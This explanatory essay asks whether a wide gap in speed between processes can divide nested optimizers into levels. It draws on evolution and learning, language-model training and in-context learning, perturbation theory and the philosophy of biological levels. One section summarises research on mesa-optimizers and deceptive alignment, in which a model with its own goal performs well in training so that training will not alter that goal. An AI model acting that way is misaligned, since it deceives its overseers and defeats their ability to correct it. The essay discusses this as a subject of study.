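# Timescale separation and levels of selection as criteria for dividing nested optimizers

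## What are nested optimizers, and why ask where one ends and the next begins?

An optimizer is a process that repeatedly changes something in a direction that raises or lowers some score. Natural selection is an optimizer that shifts a population over generations towards variants that leave more offspring. Other examples are an animal learning by trial and error and the training of a neural network, in which an algorithm reduces a measure of error by adjusting the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Two optimizers are nested when one produces or tunes the other. Natural selection produced animals that learn, and training produces language models that pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. In both cases, the first optimizer is slower than the one it produces. One proposal is to draw the line between levels where a wide gap in speed separates slow adaptation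 from fast. Biologists have suggested something similar for levels of selection, the kinds of unit (genes, cells, organisms, groups) whose heritable differences in fitness drive evolution.

Machine-learning researchers call the fast process the inner loop and the slow one the outer loop. The inner loop adapts within an episode or a lifetime, and the outer loop adjusts the inner loop's starting point or rules. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) illustrates this with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. In its simplest form, the inner loop starts each task t from shared initial weights θ and takes one gradient step of size α to reduce that task's error L_t, giving φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ). The outer loop searches for the θ that minimizes the error after this step, L_t(φ_t), summed over all tasks. The paper also maps the outer loop onto evolution and the inner loop onto lifetime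 learning, with the proviso that tuning the starting point makes sense only if the learner has limited time or data.

Meta-learning is learning that improves how a system learns. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three nested scales of it in nature. Evolution acquires very general structure, such as intuitive physics. Learning within a lifetime acquires the structure shared by a type of task, such as finding one's way around a city. Fast adaptation handles a specific case, such as finding a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each slower scale supplies assumptions that make learning at the next scale faster.

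A process's timescale is the typical time it takes to change appreciably or to settle. The timescale ratio, written ε, is the rate of the slow process divided by the rate of the fast one, so a small ε means the two timescales are far apart.

### An animal that learns

Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues (2018), in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, describe an experiment in which both loops are visible. They used *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs on the pupae of other insects. They let each female lay on pupae against either a yellow or a blue background, and twenty-four hours later put her in a tube with one yellow end and one blue end. Only females that went to the colour they had been trained on became mothers of the next generation. Four control lines went through the same procedure, but their mothers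 were picked at random. Within ten generations the four selected lines had become significantly better at learning associations, while the controls showed no consistent change. The improvement extended to other cues and other rewards, which suggests that selection had acted on learning and not only on colour preference.

In the inner loop, a wasp's tendency to approach a colour changes within a day, and the score is whether she finds a host. In the outer loop, the frequency of gene variants in the population changes once a generation, and the score is success or failure in the tube. The team found 118 sites in the genome where the selected and control lines had diverged consistently, though many of these variants had probably spread only because they were close to others under selection. A wasp's daughters don't inherit what she learned about yellow, but at most a readiness to learn.

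Fruit flies are a similar example. The New York Times (2008) described how the biologist Kawecki and his colleagues spiked either orange or pineapple jelly with bitter quinine, then bred from the eggs that flies later laid on the other flavour. They swapped the spiked flavour each generation, so an inborn dislike of orange would not have helped for long. Within fifteen generations, the flies had evolved to learn faster. In longer-lived species, a generation takes far longer than learning can. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* puts a generation of humans or great apes at about 25 years, or nearly 800 million seconds. A person can learn a new face in a few seconds.

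The inner loop, however, can itself contain more than one process. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition* (2017), flies took about ten minutes to start avoiding a bitter food. When the experimenters switched which food was bitter, the flies reversed their preference faster than they had formed it. A standard model of conditioning predicts equal rates. Something in the fly had changed how fast it learned, and the change happened far too quickly for evolution to be responsible.

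### A language model that adapts in context

The second example is a language model trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a small model with about 500 million weights. Each update used 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words) and took about 1.21 seconds, and training made 38,147 updates in about 13 hours. The score was the model's error in predicting the next token.

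These numbers also show why update frequency, the number of times a component changes per unit of time, differs from timescale. The weights changed almost every second, but each change was small, and the model took hours to become good.

In-context learning is the trained model's adaptation to the text in front of it while its weights stay fixed. The adaptation happens in the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it reads, which change with every token. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an inner loop that emerges from the outer loop of training. On their account, any kind of sequence in which earlier material helps with later predictions gives rise to some in-context learning, which includes following an instruction and working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

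The score for the fast change is harder to identify here than it was for the wasp. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reviews several rival accounts. In one, the network has learned to run something like gradient descent internally, and the score is its error on the examples in the prompt. In another, the network performs implicit Bayesian inference, weighing hypotheses about which task it faces. In a third, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carry a compact representation of the task, which sounds closer to recognising a familiar task than to improving at a new one step by step. In-context learning is plainly adaptation, but the extent to which it is optimization is therefore an open question.

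The gap in speed is easier to establish. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) reports a model with three billion weights trained with 310,000 updates. In the last and longest stage, each update averaged over 4,096 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or at most about 16.8 million tokens. The model could adapt to thousands of separate texts, each from scratch, before its weights changed once. After training, the weights usually don't change at all, so ε is zero during deployment. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes a conventional system as rereading whatever the user has supplied on every request and discarding it when the request ends.

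### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the two levels the names now common in AI safety. The base optimizer is the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself carries out optimization. They use *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, to mean one level below rather than one level above. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the trained model has come to use in choosing its outputs, and the two can diverge. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selects roughly for reproductive success but produced human brains that pursue other things and sometimes decide against having children. They call the analogy evocative but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

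They use "optimizer" more narrowly than above, to mean a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer is the person who designed it, because the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger defended this definition on the podcast AXRP, arguing that two models can behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by following rules of thumb, and then behave quite differently in a new setting. Behaviour in training therefore can't show which kind of model it is. The definition is hard to apply, however, and *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of the same work, acknowledges that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

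This two-level picture assumes a clear line between the training process and the model it trains. Speed doesn't define that line, but it affects how the two interact. Hubinger and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a goal of its own performs well in training so that training won't change that goal. If such a model has not yet learned what training rewards, whether it becomes deceptive or properly aligned depends partly on how quickly it comes to understand the base objective compared with how quickly weight updates might correct its goal. A model with memory that persists across episodes could build on its earlier reasoning faster than the updates align it. They call this analysis speculative, and it is, but it gives a practical reason to care which process is faster and by how much.

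### Systems with more than two levels

*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) describes a simulation with three nested loops. In the fastest, a small network receives two signals during a one-second trial, and its activity changes at each of the trial's 50 steps. After every trial, a reward signal modifies the network's connections, and 400 trials make a lifetime. After every lifetime, an evolutionary algorithm compares 500 mutated copies by their average error over the last 100 trials, then adjusts the innate weight and plasticity of each connection. After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn a task they had not encountered during their evolution.

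Miconi notes that the middle loop, learning within a lifetime, corresponds to the outer loop of an ordinary meta-learning experiment. Relative to evolution, it is an inner loop. "Inner" and "outer" therefore describe a loop's relation to its neighbours, and anyone who divides this system with a single line has to justify placing it above or below the middle loop. It is not obvious from the ratios of 50 and 400 where the line should go. The same difficulty arises with language models. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which a model was given a series of related tasks within one context and learned the later ones faster, which amounts to another loop inside the prompt.

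A fast process can also change the slow one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, to graded answers and to a means of running itself. The model used its own reasoning, without gradient descent, to edit its weights, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. The reasoning took place in context, where the inner loop is supposed to be, but it produced a lasting change of the kind that normally comes from the outer loop.

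### Four claims in the timescale proposal

Two more terms are needed to state the proposal exactly. A selecting level is the process that shapes or filters the learners or organisms below it, whether or not it has goals. An agentic level is one whose behaviour is properly explained by goals it pursues; what "properly" requires is a dispute of its own. In its plainest form the proposal is to measure how fast each process changes and draw the boundary where ε is small, since a slow process then barely moves while the fast one settles. People who find this attractive may have any of four claims in mind:

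1. The levels are distinct.
2. Speed orders them, with the slower level outside and the faster one inside.
3. One level is agentic and the other only selects.
4. The boundary is there whoever describes the system.

The wasps support the first claim well, because learning changes a nervous system and selection changes a pool of genes. But the flies that learned to learn faster show that there may be further levels, or a continuous range of speeds, between learning and selection.

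*Evolutions Building Evolutions*, a forum post, supports the second claim by arranging genetic evolution, individual learning and the spread of ideas as a series of searches, each of which builds a faster one. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) also supports it, ordering the components of a learning system by update frequency. If two components update equally often, an extra rule ranks the one whose result the other depends on as faster. The ranking is therefore based partly on dependence, and two levels could be distinct without differing in speed.

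The third claim goes much further. Lampinen and colleagues count a network that stores a cue and repeats it after a delay as a minimal in-context learner. It adapts far faster than its weights change in training, and we can explain its behavior without attributing goals to it. In the wasp experiment, the people choosing the mothers had a definite aim, so the slow level included agents.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible objection to the fourth claim. It shows that when a transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models, processes a prompt, the computation is mathematically equivalent to one with no prompt and slightly different weights. An analyst can therefore describe the same event as a change of context or as a temporary change of weights. The stored weights don't change, which favours the usual description. Under either description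 the change lasts only as long as the prompt, so the two agree on the gap in speed but differ on which part of the system is adapting.

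## Why would a gap between fast and slow change create two levels?

When some quantities in a system change much faster than others, one complicated description of the system can split into two simpler ones. One describes how the fast quantities change while the slow ones stay fixed, and the other describes how the slow quantities change once the fast ones have settled. Two branches of mathematics explain when this split works. One began in economics and deals with systems whose parts affect one another weakly. The other, singular perturbation theory, deals with equations in which one variable changes much faster than another.

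### Rooms and cubicles

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems made of blocks with strong links inside each block and weak links between blocks. They showed that in the short run each block behaves like an independent subsystem, while in the long run the whole system behaves like an aggregate system with one variable per block. This result justified economists' practice of studying one part of an economy at a time and ignoring its weak links to the rest.

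Simon named the property near-decomposability. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, gives it two conditions: each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Simon's 1962 illustration is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, fairly good insulation between its rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room soon reach a common temperature, but the rooms take much longer to equalize with each other. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

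The smallest such building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, let heat flow at rate 1 between the two cubicles of a room and at rate δ between any two cubicles in different rooms. The temperature of the first cubicle in room A then changes at the rate

a₁′ = (a₂ − a₁) + δ(b₁ − a₁) + δ(b₂ − a₁),

where the prime means "rate of change". The other three cubicles follow equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the one for a₁ gives

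(a₁ − a₂)′ = −(2 + 2δ)(a₁ − a₂),

so the difference within a room shrinks exponentially at the rate 2 + 2δ. The same holds in room B. If D is the difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms, the equations give D′ = −4δD, so D shrinks at the rate 4δ. The average over the whole building never changes, because no heat escapes.

Suppose δ is 0.01, the cubicles in room A start at 28 and 20 degrees, and those in room B start at 18 and 14, so the room averages are 24 and 16. After 2 units of time, the cubicles in room A differ by only 0.14 degrees, but the room averages still differ by 7.4. The averages take about 100 units to come within 0.15 degrees of each other.

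The relaxation rates here are 0.04 and 2.02. The empty interval between them is the spectral gap, and the fast rate is about 50 times the slow one. At δ = 0.1, the rates are 0.4 and 2.2, a ratio of 5.5. At δ = 1, every rate equals 4 and the ratio is 1. Heat then crosses the wall between rooms as easily as it crosses a partition, and we could pair a₁ with b₁ as sensibly as with a₂. The rooms stop being units gradually as δ rises, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

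The size of the gap determines how long the two-level description is useful. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* applies the theory to evolving populations and identifies a window of time in which each block has nearly settled internally but the whole has not. At δ = 0.01, the building's window runs from about 2 units of time to 25 or more. At δ = 0.1, the difference between the rooms has shrunk by more than half by the time the cubicles within each room agree closely, so there is almost no window. Weinberger concludes from cases like this that whether two subsystems count as independent generally depends on the length of time we consider.

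The theory also covers random processes, in which the numbers in the matrix are probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) shows that after a fairly short time, the chance of being in a particular state of a block no longer depends on where in that block the process started. Much later, it no longer depends on which block the process started in. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on how hard it would be to break each block up further. The second factor matters in the building example because a room with one thick partition has a slow rate of its own, so a single thermometer would misrepresent it.

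We can also reason in the other direction, from the gap to the groups. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010) starts from a matrix of links without knowing the blocks, and uses Simon-Ando theory to find them. One application is to group a molecule's shapes into sets in which it stays for a long time. This matters for the timescale proposal because a gap can reveal groups that nobody had labelled in advance.

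### When the fast variable settles

The cubicles are all alike, and the slow rate comes entirely from weak links between rooms. In an animal that evolves and learns, by contrast, the two processes differ in kind and one of them is slow in itself. Singular perturbation theory fits this case better. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* write the general form as

εx′ = f(x, y),  y′ = g(x, y),

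where x is the fast variable, y is the slow one and ε is a small positive number. Dividing the first equation by ε shows why x is fast: it changes at the rate f/ε, which is large unless f is close to zero. So x moves quickly until it is near a value x*(y) at which f is zero, which is where it would rest if y stood still. After that, y changes approximately according to

y′ = g(x*(y), y).

This reduced equation no longer contains x as a separate variable, so the slow process responds only to the value at which the fast one settles.

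The notes illustrate this with εx′ = −x + sin y and y′ = 1, in which x follows sin y as it oscillates. The effect of x's starting point decays as e^(−t/ε), after which x is very nearly sin(y − ε), so it follows sin y with a delay of ε.

Tikhonov's theorem says when we can trust the reduced equation. Bersani, Bersani and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamical aspects of the total QSSA in Enzyme Kinetics*, set out its conditions in full. With x as the fast variable, they amount to the following:

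- The functions f and g are continuous, and the full and reduced equations each have exactly one solution from a given starting point.
- For every y in the relevant range there is a resting value x*(y), which varies continuously with y and satisfies f(x*(y), y) = 0. No other resting value lies arbitrarily close to it.
- The resting value is stable, and uniformly so across the range: if we freeze y and push x slightly away, x returns. The lecture notes give a convenient test, which is that every eigenvalue of the matrix ∂f/∂x at x*(y) has a real part no greater than −a₀, for some fixed a₀ > 0. With a single fast variable, this means that f slopes downwards there.
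- The starting point lies in the basin of attraction: with y frozen at its initial value y₀, x travels from x₀ to x*(y₀).

As ε approaches zero, the true y then approaches the solution of the reduced equation, and the true x approaches x*(y). *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* (2023) explains that the fast variable first has to jump from its initial value to the neighbourhood of the resting value, so the result for x holds only after the start. According to the lecture notes, x comes within a distance of order ε of its resting value in a time of order ε|log ε|. Their bound on the error in y grows exponentially with time, so the guarantee for y holds only for a limited period.

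These conditions require more than a difference in speed. For example, in εx′ = y + x − x³, x is the fast variable and y is the slow one. At y = 0, x settles at either 1 or −1 depending on where it starts, so y alone doesn't determine the settled value. If x starts near −1 and y rises slowly past about 0.385, the lower resting value disappears and x jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15. The jump happens however slowly y rises, so even a very small ε doesn't ensure that gradual change at the slow level produces gradual change at the fast one.

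Some fast processes never settle. When the fast influence on a slow variable repeats in a regular cycle, the slow variable approximately follows the average over the cycle. The lecture notes prove that the error stays of order ε for times of order 1/ε. Natural selection on learning looks more like this case than like Tikhonov's. The wasps in Kraaijeveld and colleagues' experiment started learning afresh in every generation, so selection could respond only to how well wasps with certain genes tended to do, not to a final state of learning. Learners whose individual steps are noisy need a further theory.

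### What Fenichel's theorem adds

Tikhonov's theorem describes the limit as ε shrinks to zero. In any real system where both processes run, ε is greater than zero, and Fenichel's theorem covers this case when ε is small enough. The resting values x*(y) form a curve or surface called the critical manifold. Suppose it is bounded and includes its edges, and that nearby states approach it or leave it exponentially fast in every direction across it. Then for every sufficiently small ε, the full system also has a surface close to this one, and a state that starts on the new surface stays on it until it reaches an edge. *The Slow Invariant Manifold of the Lorenz--Krishnamurthy Model* (2018) gives the distance between the two surfaces as of order ε. Motion along the new surface has a speed of order ε on the fast clock, and *Slow Invariant Manifolds of Slow-Fast Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives this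 slowness as the reason it is called the slow manifold.

The theorem strengthens the case for distinct levels by showing that the full equations contain an exact slow motion, which the reduced equation approximates. The slow description is therefore more than a convenient approximation. But the theorem doesn't give a numerical threshold for "sufficiently small". *Accuracy Versus Predominance* (Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem in enzyme chemistry, where researchers have used the method for decades and still debate which quantity has to be small, and compared with what.

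### Ashby's two-speed machine

The homeostat, an early machine described in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), used the same division of labour to adapt. It was a set of connected units whose magnets moved in response to one another. The magnets' positions were among its main variables, which changed continuously. Other variables, which Ashby called step-functions, determined how the units affected one another. They stayed constant until the main variables strayed too far, then jumped to new values and kept jumping until the machine happened on a stable arrangement.

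Ashby explained the advantage by comparing the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would trigger changes in its step-functions until one of them reversed the effect. In one test, Ashby joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached new settings that made it stable. When the operator removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings only worked while the magnets were joined.

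Ashby also gave an argument for why a slow variable should stay constant while the fast ones act. Suppose that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant during each set of tests, or the results wouldn't have been regular. We can therefore infer a hidden variable that changes rarely when a system switches between two regular patterns of behaviour.

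In a lecture on this work, Di Paolo (2006) explains that the scheme suits organisms that face frequent small disturbances and only occasional lasting changes in their conditions. The gap in speed therefore depends partly on the surroundings. Unlike Tikhonov's y, a step-function has no fixed slow rate, and a homeostat that someone kept disrupting would change its settings often. We would measure different values of ε for a homeostat in calm and turbulent conditions, even with its design unchanged.

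### A learner and a moving target

The following pair of equations is about as simple as two coupled adaptive processes can be:

x′ = −(x − y),  y′ = −ε(y + x).

Here x is a learner that moves towards a target y. The target drifts towards −x, the point opposite the learner's position. Time is in units of the learner's settling time, so ε now multiplies the slow equation instead of appearing in the fast one, but the two forms are equivalent.

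If we freeze y, the learner settles at x = y from any starting point, so Tikhonov's conditions hold. Substituting x = y into the second equation gives the reduced model y′ = −2εy, in which the target shrinks towards zero at rate 2ε.

To find the true rates, we look for solutions in which x and y shrink together at some rate r. These exist when

r² − (1 + ε)r + 2ε = 0,

and the solutions are

r = [(1 + ε) ± √(1 − 6ε + ε²)] / 2.

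| ε | Slow rate predicted by the reduced model | True slow rate | True fast rate | Fast rate divided by slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0202 | 0.990 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.870 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | none: one shared rate of 0.6, with an oscillation | none | none |

The reduced model is wrong by about 1 per cent at ε = 0.01 and about 13 per cent at ε = 0.1. It assumes x = y, but Fenichel's slow manifold is the straight line x = 1.02y at ε = 0.01 and x = 1.30y at ε = 0.1. The learner lags behind a target moving towards zero, so it stays a little further from zero than the target does, and the lag grows with ε.

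Above ε ≈ 0.172, the quantity under the square root is negative. The two rates merge, and the system has a single damped oscillation. At ε = 0.2, the exponents in the solutions are −0.6 ± 0.2i, so both variables shrink at the rate 0.6 while they oscillate slowly around zero. The damping is so strong that the oscillation would be hard to notice. Still, the system no longer has separate slow and fast motions to assign to two levels, even though the target's own rate is only a fifth of the learner's.

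The rooms in the building lose their separate identity smoothly as δ rises, whereas the learner and its target switch from two distinct rates to a shared one when ε passes 0.172. That value isn't a natural threshold for levels, because the reduced model is already poor well below it and because the value depends on how strongly the target reacts to the learner. If the target didn't react at all, the rates would be exactly 1 and ε, and the learner and target would never oscillate.

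### Timescales belong to combinations of variables

So far, it has been natural to call x the fast variable and y the slow one. A small change to the equations shows that this isn't always possible. Let the target drift towards a quarter of the learner's position instead of its opposite:

x′ = −(x − y),  y′ = −ε(y − x/4).

Now set ε = 1. Each variable would settle at the rate 1 if we froze the other, so a comparison of the components shows no gap at all. Yet the coupled system relaxes at the two rates 0.5 and 1.5. The combination x + 2y shrinks at the rate 0.5, and the combination x − 2y shrinks at the rate 1.5. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, the solution is

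x = ½(e^(−0.5t) + e^(−1.5t)),  y = ¼(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t)).

Each variable changes at both rates, so neither is the slow one. A ratio of 3 is too small to support a good two-level description, but it shows that a system's timescales need not be the timescales of its parts. The same was true of the building, where no cubicle was slow or fast. The difference between the room averages changed slowly, while the differences within rooms changed quickly.

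This matters in practice in enzyme chemistry, where an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then releases the product. The standard simplification treats the complex as fast and the free substrate as slow. Bersani and colleagues tried it on a reaction with 89 units of enzyme to 100 of substrate, and it failed badly, mainly early in the reaction. When they instead used the total substrate, free plus bound, as the slow variable, the resulting curve was indistinguishable from the numerical solution of the full equations. Binding quickly reduces the free substrate but doesn't change the total, so only the total is properly slow.

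A small ratio of rates doesn't rule out this mistake. Srivastava and colleagues describe conditions in which the slow rate of the enzyme reaction is a tiny fraction of the fast one, but the standard simplification can still be badly wrong because the slow motion runs in a different direction from the one it assumes. We can avoid this by finding the slow directions from the equations themselves. *A coordinate-independent version of Hoppensteadt's convergence theorem* (2016) describes a form of the Tikhonov-Fenichel reduction that does this without requiring the variables to be labelled as slow or fast first.

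The simplest form of the timescale proposal, which compares the speeds of the processes themselves, therefore needs amending. When each process affects the other, this comparison can overstate or understate the gap between the coupled system's rates. In the first learner example, at ε = 0.1, the components' speeds differed by a factor of 10, but the system's rates differed by a factor of only 3.8. In the second, the components had the same speed, but the system's rates still differed. Ordering components by update frequency, as *Nested Learning* does, has the same weakness.

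The difficulty disappears when influence runs only one way, as in a deployed language model with fixed weights, where the weights affect the activations but nothing in the prompt affects the weights. During training, the activations help determine each weight update and the weights determine later activations, so we would have to work out which combinations of weights and activations change slowly.

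### Goals, selection and agency

Where the conditions hold, we can treat the slow quantities as constants while studying the fast ones, and replace the fast ones with their settled or average values while studying the slow ones. For nested optimizers such as natural selection and learning, this explains why a biologist can study how a wasp learns without following changes in the gene pool, and can model selection without tracking every change in every wasp's brain.

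The theorems' conditions don't include having a goal. The building satisfies them very well at δ = 0.01, although no part of it has one. It even counts as an optimizer in the broad sense, because its temperatures always change in the direction that most steeply reduces a score: the sum of the squared temperature differences between cubicles, each multiplied by the rate at which heat flows between them. So a system can have two well-separated timescales, and a score that falls steadily on both, without giving us any reason to attribute agency to either level.

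The theorems don't involve selection either. Selection needs variants that differ in how well they survive or reproduce, or at least a process that keeps some candidates and discards others, and a variable can change slowly without any of this. In a bathtub that Weinberger discusses, the water's depth changes slowly, while the pressure at the drain and the outflow adjust almost at once. The depth sets the conditions for the faster quantities, much as an outer loop does for an inner one, but it didn't produce them, tune them or choose them from alternatives.

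Which process is faster can also reverse without any change in what the two processes do. In the equations for the learner and its receding target, the two separate rates return once ε exceeds about 5.83. The target is then the fast variable, and it settles at −x before the learner has moved far. The learner still moves towards the target, and the target still moves towards the point opposite the learner. If "outer" means "slower", the learner is now the outer process, but if it means "the process that sets the task", the target still is. Philosophers disagree about whether a timescale gap makes something a level in nature, and the mathematics is compatible with either answer.

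## Are levels in nature gaps between timescales?

Biology textbooks arrange living things in levels of organization, from molecules and cells through tissues, organs and organisms to populations and ecosystems. In 2017 the philosopher James DiFrisco argued that the best way to tell these levels apart is by the rates of their processes. On this view, two processes in the same interacting system belong to different levels if one runs much faster than the other. These are levels of cause and effect in general and need not be levels of selection, because a process can have a characteristic speed without anything in it reproducing.

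### Parts, types and sizes

DiFrisco rejects three more familiar criteria: composition, organizational type and spatial size.

Composition puts a part below the whole it belongs to, but doesn't determine whether two parts share a level. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik gives the example of an elephant and a particle of waste, which are both parts of one ecosystem. If every part of a whole is one level below it, the elephant and the particle are on the same level. A sodium ion would also change level when it passed from a salt solution into an elephant.

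Sorting by type, such as "cell" or "organism", has a different problem, because it can put a whole and its parts on the same level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) points out that a blue whale's gut bacteria are parts of the whale and also organisms themselves.

Size is easy to measure but a poor guide to which things interact. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, compare a squirrel 0.1 metres high with a tree 10 metres high. Some trees produce all their seeds in occasional large bursts. One squirrel eats too few seeds to affect how this habit evolves, so the relevant interaction is between a tree and a population of squirrels. The time between bursts has evolved to roughly match a squirrel generation, about two years. But the difference in size hardly matters for how fast each species can move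 north as the climate warms, because squirrels and trees spread over similar distances.

Defining levels by rate has two advantages. According to Potochnik, DiFrisco argues that a difference in rate limits how much subsystems disturb one another, which helps keep each stable. Rates also apply to things without a clear size, including much learning. Eronen (2021), in *The levels problem in psychopathology*, observes that we can sensibly ask how long a state of rumination takes to unfold, but not how big it is.

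### Slow components as filters

DiFrisco took the idea from ecological hierarchy theory, which Allen and Starr set out in a 1982 book and O'Neill and colleagues developed in a 1986 book. O'Neill and colleagues held that higher levels change more slowly than lower ones. As Potochnik and McGill reconstruct the reasoning, higher levels must be slower because many lower-level interactions have to add up before anything changes at the higher level. Each level also filters out the rapid fluctuations of the level below.

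A simple equation shows how such a filter works. Let a slow component y follow a signal s at rate k:

y′ = −k(y − s).

If s swings up and down as sin ωt, y eventually swings too, with an amplitude of k/√(k² + ω²). When the signal's frequency ω is 100 times k, about 1 per cent of the swing gets through. When ω is a hundredth of k, more than 99.99 per cent does. So a component follows a much slower one almost perfectly but barely responds to a much faster one. If a third component follows y at a rate of k/100, about a millionth of the original swing at ω = 100k reaches it.

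O'Neill and colleagues concluded that any attempt to relate a large-scale property to detailed behaviour several layers down is bound to fail. The equation supports only a weaker claim, because the filter removes fluctuations but not lasting changes. If the average of s shifts and stays there, y shifts by the same amount. Lower levels also limit what higher ones can do. According to the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Hierarchy Theory*, they set the limits of physical possibility, since a whole can't do anything its parts can't support.

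Potochnik and McGill criticize ecological hierarchy theory for its tendency to conflate speed with level of composition. Higher levels do not always change more slowly, since a large population or an entire ecosystem can disappear suddenly, while a new complex of genes can take thousands of generations to evolve.

DiFrisco can accept the gene example, because a criterion based on rates alone doesn't require slow things to be large. Such a criterion suits nested optimizers well, because in the wasp experiment selection on genes was the slow process even though the genes were inside the wasps.

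Sudden extinction is a harder case because it shows that something can change slowly for a long time and then very quickly. Potochnik gives the similar example of old water pipes, whose solder joints deform slowly until the whole distribution system fails at once. A sudden jump can occur despite a wide gap in speed, as it does in the equation εx′ = y + x − x³.

### Evolution as learning on several timescales

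According to Potochnik, DiFrisco's account covers only the physiological processes that maintain homeostasis, meaning stable conditions inside an organism. Learning and natural selection produce lasting change, so the timescale proposal needs a separate argument for them. The most ambitious one comes from Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*. They treat evolution as a form of learning and propose seven principles:

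- **Loss function:** an evolving system minimizes some score.
- **Hierarchy of scales:** its variables change at many different rates.
- **Frequency gaps:** wide gaps between these rates separate distinct levels of organization.
- **Renormalizability:** the slower variables are enough for a statistical description of the faster ones.
- **Extension:** the system can take in variables that help sustain it and exclude those that would destabilize it.
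- **Replication:** units that process information can multiply or disappear at every level.
- **Information flow:** slower levels absorb information from faster ones during learning, and pass information back to them for prediction.

The third principle makes the spectral gap a general feature of evolving systems. To model the principles, Vanchurin and colleagues use a neural network. Its fast variables x describe the current state of an organism and its environment, and its slower variables q are the weights and biases that determine how x changes. The weights and biases change by gradient descent,

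q(t + 1) = q(t) − γ ∂H/∂q,

where γ is the learning rate and H, in the simplest case, is half the sum of the squared prediction errors.

They argue that life needs at least three timescales. The environment can change within milliseconds or seconds. The phenotype, an organism's traits and behaviour, responds within minutes or hours, as when bacteria switch from digesting glucose to digesting galactose. The genotype, the organism's inherited sequence, changes over many generations. The phenotype buffers the genotype against rapid changes in the environment, so the genotype can stay stable enough to store information for a long time.

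Some of the principles have much better support than others. The loss function comes with the choice of model, because training a neural network always requires a loss function. One of the two arguments Vanchurin and colleagues give for scales and gaps is that without them, an organism would have to discover fundamental physics before it could survive, whereas in our world an animal can judge whether water is safe to drink without knowing about molecules. This is a good reason to expect some separation of scales wherever there are organisms, but it doesn't show where the gaps are or that each gap marks a level.

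The other argument, for which Vanchurin and colleagues cite earlier work, is that learning tends to bring a system to a "self-organized critical state". That would explain a wide range of rates, but it is less clear that it would explain gaps, since critical states are best known for activity at all scales with no preferred one. Vanchurin and colleagues expect further gaps to arise through phase transitions, an idea they develop in a companion paper.

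Their case for replication is weaker. They say the principle simply reflects the fact that extra variables can raise or lower the loss, and that a system able to vary its number of units has a computational advantage. This may explain why copying would be useful, but not how a system comes to do it.

In a worked example of information flow, an organism breaks the past behaviour of its environment into waves of different frequencies, stores the size of each wave, and predicts the future by adding the waves up again, slowest first. Information then passes from slow variables to fast ones. But a sum is the same in any order, so the direction of flow is partly a choice about how to do the calculation. Starting with the slow waves makes sense because they alone give a usable rough forecast.

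Vanchurin and colleagues choose a timescale τ and sort their model's variables into three classes, according to whether they change much faster than τ, at about the same rate, or much more slowly. We could sort any set of rates this way, even an evenly spread one, so the three classes are not evidence of gaps between timescales.

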